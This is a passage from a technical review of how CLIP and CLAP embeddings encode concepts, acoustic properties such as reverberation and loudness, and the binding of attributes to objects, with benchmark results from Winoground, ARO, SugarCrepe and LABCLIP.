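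The weighted average is an existing method called projection decoding. It compares the recording with every caption in the training set and averages the embeddings of the most similar ones. Zhu and colleagues use their decomposition to explain why this works. Averaging keeps most of the recording's head (the cosine similarity between the head before and after is 0.772), replaces its tail with one from the captions (0.095 between the tail before and after), and reduces the distance to the text mean from 0.488 to 0.112. Their own method gets nearly the same scores but stores only the two means and 200 directions instead of the captions.

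The sixth row bears on whether a concept has the same direction in both modalities. It uses the same 100 values as the row above, with the means removed. The only difference is that the program receives text values along the text directions during training and audio values along the audio directions afterwards. The score falls by 5.8 points on Clotho and 14.4 on AudioCaps, so the text and audio directions in a pair are not parallel enough to be interchangeable. This doesn't prove that "siren" has two directions, because each direction mixes several sounds, and the mixture can differ between captions and recordings.

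The group trained captioning models on only the tail, the last 924 values. A model trained on text tails and tested on audio tails scored 8.8 on Clotho, barely above the 5.4 of a model with no input. A model trained and tested on audio tails scored 7.5. The tail therefore contains almost nothing that helps to write a caption, though it may still contain other information about the sound.

### Describing a recording with a list of words

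Zhang and colleagues applied SpLiCE to Microsoft's 2023 CLAP model. Their dictionary consists of the text embeddings of the 2,000 most frequent English tags in FSD50K, a collection of over 50,000 user-tagged recordings. Each recording is described by 35 to 45 words under a high penalty on the words' total weight, and by 90 to 100 under a lower penalty. As in the original SpLiCE work, they then classified recordings using the reconstructed embeddings.

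| Test, with 90 to 100 words per recording | CLAP embedding | Rebuilt from words |
|---|---|---|
| City sounds (UrbanSound8K) | 82.3% | 82.8% ± 0.6 |
| Everyday sounds (ESC-50) | 93.9% | 93.7% ± 1.1 |
| Vocal sounds, such as coughing | 80.0% | 82.1% ± 1.1 |
| Places, such as a beach | 53.8% | 55.6% ± 2.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the word lists outperform the original embeddings on several datasets, but only the gain for vocal sounds is larger than the margin of error. The lists don't make classification worse. Search improved slightly with lists of about 100 words but got clearly worse with 60 or fewer.

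COMET suggests why rebuilding an embedding from words might sometimes help. The rebuilt embedding is a weighted sum of text embeddings, much like the output of projection decoding, so it may lose part of the audio tail. SpLiCE subtracts the means before fitting a photo's embedding, but Zhang and colleagues' formula fits the audio embedding without doing so. Some of the words may therefore only rebuild the offset that all recordings share, which could partly explain why these lists are longer than the 5 to 20 concepts for a photo.

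The words depend more on the vocabulary than the scores do. For a recording with the caption "A person is pouring something metal into a dish", the top three words were "rainstick", "gold" and "rattling". After the researchers merged synonyms and words with the same root in the vocabulary, the top three were "coffee", "bongo" and "rattle". With a third vocabulary, which has one representative for each cluster of similar tags, they were "coin-spinning", "rattling" and "corn". The rebuilt embedding's cosine similarity to the original was 0.86 to 0.87 in all three cases. Only rattling appears in all three lists. Several of the other words, such as "rainstick" and "corn", fit the sound rather than the scene.

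Embeddings averaged over many recordings are easier to interpret. For the "beach" class in a dataset of places, the strongest words after "beach" were "splashing" and "children", so the recordings probably come from busy beaches. For sirens in city recordings, the strongest words suggested ambulances and police cars.

The vocabulary probably favours the model. According to Elizalde and colleagues, this CLAP model's training data included the FSD50K recordings and their web descriptions, so the tags are likely to be words that the model has already linked to sounds. Results may be worse for sounds that people rarely tag.

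### Reverberation, loudness and brightness

A list of words can only reveal properties that have words. To find the others, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts one property from a frozen embedding. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, did this for four measurements with LAION's CLAP:

- Reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels after its source stops.
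- Loudness follows the broadcasting standard, which weights frequencies roughly as the ear does.
- The spectral centroid is the average frequency of a sound, weighted by how strong each frequency is. A high value makes a sound bright.
- Relative pitch is the spectral centroid in semitones above 440 Hz, so 880 Hz is 12 and 1,760 Hz is 24.

The study's "relative pitch" is a second scale for brightness, not the note an instrument plays. A trumpet and a flute can play the same note and have different centroids, so the study doesn't test whether CLAP embeddings contain the note.

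Martel and colleagues altered each clip by a known amount. They simulated rooms with reverberation times of up to two seconds, set the loudness to a random level, or shifted the pitch by up to six semitones. After adding reverberation, they restored the original loudness so the probe couldn't use it as a clue. The table shows R², the share of the variation that a probe explained on new clips, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The left figure is for a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the embedding's 512 numbers, and the right figure is for the better of two nonlinear probes.

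| Property | White noise | Single notes | Speech | Unmastered music | Finished songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberation time | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.77 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.80 |
| Loudness | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.96 |
| Centroid in hertz | below −1 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.90 | below −1 / 0.89 | below −1 / 0.60 | −0.06 / 0.84 |
| Centroid in semitones | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.36 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.90 |

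All four properties can be recovered from the embeddings, though captions rarely mention them. The linear probe's average error for reverberation time on speech was 0.12 seconds.

Martel and colleagues conclude that reverberation, loudness and relative pitch are roughly linear in the embedding, while the centroid in hertz lies on a curved surface. The failures with hertz may instead come from incomplete training. A linear probe can score near 0 by always predicting the average, so a score far below 0 suggests that training stopped before it found the best weights. Each training step changes each weight by only about 0.001, so the probe needs many steps to predict values in the thousands of hertz. It failed completely on the three smallest datasets, where it took the fewest steps, and did better on the two largest. The difference between the results in hertz and semitones may therefore come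 largely from the size of the numbers.

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the embedding space. If CLAP had one "reverberation" direction, probes trained on speech and on music should have the same direction. For loudness, the directions from different datasets had cosine similarities of 0.29 to 0.60, where unrelated directions would have about 0.035. For reverberation, most similarities were between 0.17 and 0.46, but the two music datasets had a similarity of 0.86. For relative pitch, most pairs were no more similar than chance. Some disagreement is normal because a probe's weights also depend on what other content they have to cancel out, but a direction that predicts brightness in speech evidently does little to predict it in music.

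These properties do not come from training on captions. In tests on speech, a linear probe on each of the eight other audio models explained at least 87% of the variation in reverberation time, even for Wav2Vec2, which learned from speech without captions. Wav2Vec2 and two others retained no information about loudness because they bring every recording to the same level before processing it.

The group also applied the reverberation probe, trained on recordings of speech, to text embeddings. The predicted reverberation times rose in the right order for "slightly reverberant" (0.82 seconds), "moderately reverberant" (1.10) and "highly reverberant" (1.80). "Recording studio" got 0.09, "living room" 0.29 and "concert hall" 1.13, but "cathedral" got only 0.89. The same experiment with loudness produced no consistent order, even though the loudness probe explained 92% of the variation for recordings.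 The experiments used only a few hand-picked phrases, so the results are only illustrative. A difference between reverberation and loudness is plausible, though, because "a loud engine" describes the engine, while the level of the recording also depends on the distance to the microphone and the volume setting.

### Timbre and human listeners

Deng, Pardo and Pappas (2025), in *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?*, compared CLAP's similarities with human ratings. They used an existing dataset in which 34 musically trained listeners had rated clips of 61 Chinese and Western instruments on 16 descriptions, such as bright, dark and raspy. For each description, they correlated the instruments' ratings with the cosine similarities between the clips and the description.

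| Model | Average correlation over 16 words | Words with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 0.117 | 12 |
| Microsoft CLAP | 0.027 | 7 |
| OpenFLAM | 0.021 | 7 |
| MuQ-MuLan (music only) | −0.011 | 7 |

The best average correlation is close to zero, and for the other three models fewer than half the words correlate positively. The prompts may be partly responsible, since they were the bare descriptions. "Bright" and "dark" usually refer to light, and label wording considerably affected CLIP's accuracy.

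In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues tested whether changing a recording's sound to match a word moved the clip closer to that word in the embedding space. They used a crowdsourced dataset of the equalisation (making some frequencies louder or softer) and reverberation settings that people associate with words like "warm", and applied the settings for 40 words to three pieces of music at five strengths. With LAION-CLAP, the similarity between clip and word tended to rise with strength in 83% of cases for reverberation and 62% for equalisation, where 50% would be chance. The most reliable words across all models included "haunting", "church", "spacious" and "echo".

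This fits the text results of Martel and colleagues. People often write about echo and large rooms, and CLAP's text embeddings place the words for them sensibly. Few captions describe the balance of frequencies, and the link between sound and words is weak for that property.

CLAP's audio encoder may capture more about timbre than comparisons with words show. *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings* (Tian, Lattner and Saitis, 2025) tested whether distances between embeddings agree with 2,614 human ratings of how similar two sounds are, taken from 21 older datasets with 334 sounds. The best of the 18 representations tested came from inside Microsoft's 2023 CLAP model. It consists of the average and spread of each feature over time and frequency in nine blocks of the audio encoder, a method from image style transfer. It clearly beat the model's output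 embedding. Simple spectral descriptors that need no training also beat many of the trained models.

The encoder's inner layers thus match human hearing better than its output does. The output may still encode timbre, however. The distance between two embeddings depends on all their differences, and in the output, differences in what the sound is may outweigh differences in how it sounds. Training a probe to predict the listeners' ratings from the output embedding could test whether it still encodes timbre.

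### What captions leave out

The audio embedding can contain properties that captions omit, such as loudness, but zero-shot classification can't use them without a text embedding that corresponds to them. In the first Microsoft CLAP paper, Elizalde and colleagues report 19.7% zero-shot accuracy for recognising the tonic, the home note, compared with 95.3% for the best version trained on labelled examples. For music genres, the figures are 25.2% and 91.3%. Some of the difference comes from the labelled training itself, but the supervised results at least show that the sounds contain enough information for both tasks.

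The contrastive loss should produce this pattern, since it lets recordings with the same captions differ only in directions perpendicular to the caption embeddings. In Zhu and colleagues' decomposition, such differences would belong in the tail, because they don't vary with the captions. The tail's poor captioning scores are consistent with this, but a tail of pure noise would also score poorly.

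Linear probes for loudness, reverberation and brightness could settle which it is if they were trained separately on the 100 head values and the 924 tail values of each audio embedding. If the tail predicts loudness well and the head doesn't, the tail holds information about sound that captions leave out. Reverberation might be in the head instead, because captions mention churches and echoes. If the encoder's inner layers predict a listener's rating of timbre but neither part of the embedding does, the encoder discarded that information on the way to the shared space.

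## Lists of concepts and the relations between them

SpLiCE and sparse autoencoders produce codes that are lists of concepts. A list with "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" fits a photo of a red cube and a blue sphere as well as it fits a photo of a blue cube and a red sphere, because it doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape. Researchers call this link between a property and its object "binding". The term also covers who does what to whom, as in "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog".

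*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) separates binding into two abilities, and a model that binds has both. A model recognises concepts if every colour and shape in the scene scores higher than any that is absent, so for the first photo "red" and "blue" must both score higher than "green". It recognises objects if every object in the scene scores higher than every combination of colour and shape that isn't there, so "red cube" must score higher than "blue cube".

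### Why a sum of concepts can't bind

Suppose an encoder has the directions (3, 1) for red, (1, 2) for blue, (2, 1) for cube and (1, 4) for sphere, and embeds a scene as their sum. A red cube and a blue sphere give (7, 8). A blue cube and a red sphere also give (7, 8), because the encoder adds the same four vectors in a different order. The two embeddings are still identical after scaling to length 1.

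Binding already fails if only the text embeddings are sums. Write *r*, *b*, *c* and *s* for the text directions of red, blue, cube and sphere, and *x* for any photo embedding. Then

$$
x\cdot(r+c)+x\cdot(b+s)=x\cdot(b+c)+x\cdot(r+s)
$$

For the first photo, the left side adds the scores of the two objects that are there, and the right side adds the scores of the two combinations that aren't. The totals are equal, so the real objects can't both beat the absent ones, however good the image encoder is. (This is exact before the model scales the text embeddings to length 1, and it stays exact afterwards if the four sums are equally long.)

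The linear representation hypothesis can accommodate binding if "red cube" has a direction of its own, but this takes many more directions. Eight colours and three shapes need 11 directions as separate concepts and 24 as combinations. Three properties with 50 possible values each give 125,000 combinations.

### Tests with reordered captions

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 examples put together by four experts. Each example has two photos and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". A model gets the text point if it picks the right caption for both photos, the image point if it picks the right photo for both captions, and the group point if it does both.

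| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

A model that guesses gets the group point one time in six, because the two true pairs must have the two highest of the four scores, and there are six ways to choose two of the four.

CLIP does worse than guessing when it has to choose the right photo for each of two captions that contain the same words in a different order. A model that ignored word order would embed both captions identically, choose the same photo for both, and never earn the image point. CLIP's score of 10.5% suggests that it mostly does something like this. Its text score, for choosing the right caption for each photo, matched people's only on 26 examples. Many of these are short, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", where the captions mention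 different things. On the 233 examples that swap words that describe relations or properties, its text score was 22.8%.

Some of Winoground's difficulty is unrelated to binding. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), later work found that 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning about the photo and the text, and 12.5% contain unusual or almost ungrammatical text. The benchmark's small size, 400 examples, also makes it hard to tell which kinds of relation a model fails on.

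Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) avoided these problems in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* by using artificial scenes. Their three datasets contain single objects, pairs of objects, and objects in a spatial or other relation. CLIP could combine concepts for single objects, where a list is enough because "red" and "cube" can only mean a red cube. Its performance dropped sharply when it had to bind concepts. They also tested models from linguistics that use grammatical rules to build a phrase's vector from its words, and the best did no better than chance.

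The largest of these tests is ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases from *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022). A bag of words is a text reduced to its words without their order. One part of ARO tests whether a model can tell if "the horse is eating the grass" or "the grass is eating the horse" fits a photo. Another part swaps properties, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". The remaining two parts pair a photo's original caption with four scrambled versions of it. NegCLIP, in the last column, is the version of CLIP that the group trained further to fix the bag-of-words behavior.

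| Task | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations (23,937 cases) | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Properties (28,748 cases) | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Original or scrambled caption, MSCOCO | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Original or scrambled caption, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 91% |

### Why training rarely rewards word order

CLIP learned surprisingly little about relations, although many of its 400 million training captions describe them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace this to the contrastive loss, which only trains the model to tell a caption from the others in the batch. Web captions are so varied that a batch seldom contains two captions with the same words in a different order.

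In the earlier batch, the right caption has a similarity of 0.3 with the photo and two unrelated captions have 0.2. At a scale of 100, the loss for this row was 0.00009, so there is almost nothing left to learn from this photo. Adding a reordered version of the right caption to the batch raises the loss to 0.69, because a model that ignores word order gives both captions a similarity of 0.3 and splits the probability evenly between them. A model that fully minimized the loss would have to capture binding, because a photo goes with its own caption more often than with the reordered one. But training compares the photo with the reordered caption only when both are in the same batch.

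To test whether search requires word order, the group scrambled the MSCOCO captions and used CLIP to find the right one for each photo. With all words shuffled, the right caption still came first for 34.1% of photos, down from 50.3%. With only nouns and adjectives shuffled, it came first for 42.0%. They call such losses marginal, which understates a drop of about a third. Still, a model can do well at CLIP's training task while making little use of word order.

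NegCLIP is a CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on MSCOCO with wrong captions that ordinary training batches lack. A program creates one for each caption by swapping its nouns, adjectives, verbs or phrases. The batch also includes similar photos with their own captions, so the model has to tell near-identical scenes apart. The fine-tuning hardly lowered its scores on ordinary classification and search.

NegCLIP's 81% on ARO's relations is an average that gives each of the 48 relations the same weight. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up about two thirds of the cases, and on those NegCLIP scores 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy rose from 47% to 99% on "wearing" and from 58% to 97% on "sitting on", but fell from 56% to 29% on "behind". "The shirt is wearing the man" is implausible whatever the photo shows, whereas "the lamp is to the left of the chair" is as plausible as its reverse. Much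 of the improvement may therefore come from learning which sentences are plausible, which doesn't require the photo.

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found this weakness in every benchmark of this kind they examined, with models that never saw the image beating the best image-text models. In their own benchmark, a language model writes wrong captions that are fluent and make sense, and a filtering step removes remaining clues that would reveal the right caption without the image. When they retested the proposed fixes, they concluded that earlier work had "hugely overestimated" the improvements. NegCLIP still helps on SugarCrepe, but its gain over CLIP on the part that swaps words is 13 points (75% against 62%), compared with 40 points on ARO's scrambled MSCOCO captions.

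### Binding within one modality

All these tests compare a photo with a caption, so a failure could come from the image embedding, the text embedding or the comparison. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested each embedding separately, using three sets of artificial scenes with two objects: CLEVR, which shows simple coloured shapes, and PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE, which show animals with different properties.

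Researchers trained a linear probe for each kind of object. The "cube" probe, for example, predicts the colour of the cube from an embedding. The training and test scenes shared no pairings of property and object, so the probes couldn't rely on memorised combinations. Across three datasets, the probes were right for 95% to 99% of image embeddings and 99% to 100% of text embeddings. But when CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right 50% to 58% of the time.

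The study's baseline for the probes is guessing among eight colours, which gives 12%. This is too low, because a probe could be right half the time from an embedding that encoded only the list "red, blue, cube, sphere", by picking one of the two colours. The group also trained encoders to recognise properties without linking them to objects, and probes on these reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Even untrained networks keep some binding information that a probe can read. In Uselis and colleagues' version of the test, a probe identified the objects from an untrained encoder's embedding 71% of the time for images and 60% for text, compared with 96% and 100% for CLIP.

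Koishigarina and colleagues tested CLIP on a search task with images full of green spheres and red cubes. Half of the images also contained one red sphere, so both kinds of image had the same colors and shapes. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the image, while the same classifier on an untrained encoder did no better than chance. Zero-shot classification with captions also stayed at chance.

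The image and text embeddings thus each contain binding information, but their dot product loses it. As a three-coordinate example, suppose the first coordinate holds the list of concepts, the second holds the image encoder's code for which colour belongs to which object, and the third holds the text encoder's code for the same thing.

- photo of a red cube and a blue sphere: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- its caption: (0.8, 0, 0.6)
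- the caption with the colours swapped: (0.8, 0, −0.6)

Both captions have a similarity of 0.64 with the photo, though a probe could distinguish them using only the third coordinate. If a matrix moves each caption's third coordinate into the second, the similarities become 1 and 0.28.

The group's correction, LABCLIP, is such a matrix. It multiplies the text embeddings and starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. It is trained with the contrastive loss on batches that include swapped captions, while both encoders stay frozen. It has about 590,000 parameters, compared with 428 million for the whole model. The table shows how often each version chose the right caption over the swapped one.

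| Scenes | CLIP | With the matrix | CLIP fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR | 53% | 97% | 100% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 94% | 100% |

In these scenes, both captions are equally plausible, so the matrix must use the photo to choose between them. With real photos, it may also learn which sentences are plausible. It can do this because image embeddings all lie in one region and share a large component, whose dot product with a corrected caption depends only on the text. After training on MSCOCO, the matrix raised the score on ARO's relations from 63% to 82% and on SugarCrepe's swapped words from 62% to 74%. After training on CC3M, which is less like the test photos, it reached 78% and 68%. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying photos of single objects.

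The result adds to the dispute over whether a concept has the same direction in both modalities. The weights of the image and text probes had cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.20 before the correction and 0.65 to 0.78 after it, compared with 0.58 for the two baseball atoms. Probe weights are only a rough guide to directions, but the low similarities before the correction suggest that the encoders agree much less on binding than on which concepts are present.

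### Why the encoders disagree

Uselis and the same two colleagues examined the geometry more closely in 2026, using CLIP ViT-B/32 and DINOv2. They averaged the embeddings of all the scenes with a red cube to get a vector for "red cube". With a separate vector for each position an object can have, the sum of two such object vectors explained 92% of the variance in CLIP's text embeddings and 84% in its image embeddings. Sums of separate colour and shape vectors explained 84% for text and 71% for images. Subtracting the "red cube" vector from a scene's embedding and adding the "green cube" vector gives a result that behaves like the embedding of the edited scene.

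Next, they subtracted the concept vectors from every embedding and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy for concepts fell from 100% to 6% for text and from 94% to 5% for images, but accuracy for objects was still 99% for text and 85% for images. Subtracting the object vectors instead destroyed accuracy for both concepts and objects. CLIP's embeddings therefore contain information about combinations of concepts that isn't in the sum of the concept vectors.

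But this information follows no simple rule. The group trained small networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its colours and shapes, and tested them on objects absent from training. The predicted embeddings mostly had the right concepts, with over 80% accuracy once training covered more than 30% of the possible objects. They seldom had the right objects, and object accuracy for CLIP's image embeddings never exceeded 20%. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns combinations more or less one by one. If the image and text encoders embed "purple cylinder" differently, nothing ensures that their embeddings match when the combination is rare in training.

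This result seems to conflict with LABCLIP, where a single matrix aligned the two encoders. If the matrix was also tested on new combinations, as the probes were, the encoders must share more structure than the small networks could find. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) describes the improvements from LABCLIP and similar methods as brittle on unseen combinations, which fits the more pessimistic result from the small networks. The tasks in the two studies also differ, since a probe only has to read the colour from a finished embedding, while the small networks have to produce the whole embedding from the colour and the shape.

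Using a single vector for each input doesn't cause the weakness. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders like CLIP's from scratch on artificial scenes, written as sequences of symbols, and tested them only on unseen objects. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them before they could bind the others. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to almost perfect as the share of objects seen in training increased from 30% to 40%.

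Small networks could predict these models' embeddings well. The formula that fitted best adds the concept vectors together, then adds the product of all four. It uses different vectors for the first and second object, because swapping the colours would otherwise leave the product unchanged. A simpler version, which multiplies colour by shape within each object, shows how products can separate two scenes that the sums confuse. With the example vectors multiplied entry by entry, red times cube is (6, 1) and blue times sphere is (1, 8), which add up to (7, 9). For the swapped scene, blue times cube is (2, 2) and red times sphere is (3, 4), which add up to (5, 6). Among about 500 trained models, those that fitted the best-fitting formula more closely also recognised more unseen objects. For CLIP and DINOv2, the formula recovered the concepts but almost none of the objects.

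These scenes are artificial because no set of real photos contains every combination of properties. The study also leaves out the SigLIP family, which has replaced OpenAI's CLIP in many systems. SigLIP's sigmoid loss compares a photo only with the captions in its batch, so unless the batch includes reordered captions, the loss should do just as little to encourage binding.

*TIE* (2026) looks for binding, meaning which property belongs to which object, inside CLIP's text encoder, which many image generators use to process prompts. Ordinary similarity measures on the encoder's final word vectors barely distinguish a property paired with its own object from a property paired with another object in the prompt. Attention between the two words in the encoder's first layer does distinguish these pairs. This is compatible with the near-perfect results of the text probes, since a trained probe can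 find a pattern that plain similarity misses.

### Order and properties in sound

In a recording, binding includes the order of events. "A dog barks, then a siren starts" and "a siren starts, then a dog barks" contain the same sounds, so a CLAP model that only adds up the sounds can't tell them apart.

*CompA* (2023) introduced two tests, built mostly from real recordings that experts had annotated. One tests whether a model can recognize the order of sounds. The other tests whether it links a property to the right sound, for example by distinguishing a man laughing while a baby cries from a baby laughing while a man cries. The audio-text models of the time did only slightly better than chance. CompA-CLAP, a version of CLAP fine-tuned for such distinctions, did clearly better.

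*T-CLAP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also found that CLAP captures little about time. The team used language models and mixing strategies to produce captions that differ in the order of events, then fine-tuned CLAP with an additional loss for telling them apart. Like NegCLIP, this method adds the wrong captions that ordinary batches lack.

CLAP's training data rewarded learning order even less than CLIP's did. LAION's captions for two million AudioSet clips came from tags, and the tags "siren" and "dog" don't indicate which sound came first. Microsoft's first CLAP model trained on random five-second pieces of audio, so a caption about two events could be paired with a piece that contained only one of them.

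LABCLIP's matrix works for photos, but a matrix could repair CLAP only if the audio embedding contains the order of the sounds. To test this, one could join a bark and a siren in both orders, many times with different recordings, and train a linear probe to tell the orders apart from the audio embedding alone. If the probe succeeds where captions fail, the order is lost when the audio and text embeddings are compared, as binding is in CLIP. If the probe fails, the audio encoder has to change.

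### What a list of concepts leaves out

SpLiCE's lists preserved nearly all of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on several datasets, but that test hardly depends on binding, meaning which attribute belongs to which object. A list can therefore contain everything CLIP compares across modalities and still omit which cube was red. Bhalla and colleagues called much of what their lists omit "non-semantic", but the cube's colour is surely semantic, and Uselis and colleagues could still read it after removing all the concepts.

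Omitting the relations between concepts matters most when another system uses the whole embedding. A classifier fitted on image embeddings can learn to detect a red sphere among red cubes and green spheres, but the list of concepts in its input would be the same whether it answers yes or no. An explanation that names "red" and "sphere" would look reasonable without explaining the decision.

A learned dictionary could capture which colour belongs to which shape better than a fixed list of words, because an SAE may learn an atom for "red cube" if this helps it rebuild the embeddings. One could test this by training the probes of Koishigarina and colleagues on the sparse codes, the rebuilt embeddings and the reconstruction error, using scenes where every colour occurs with every shape. If the probes can recover the cube's colour only from the error, the dictionary has missed the binding. If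 they can recover it from the codes, one could then check whether single atoms respond to one combination or whether the colour can be read only from the strengths of many atoms.
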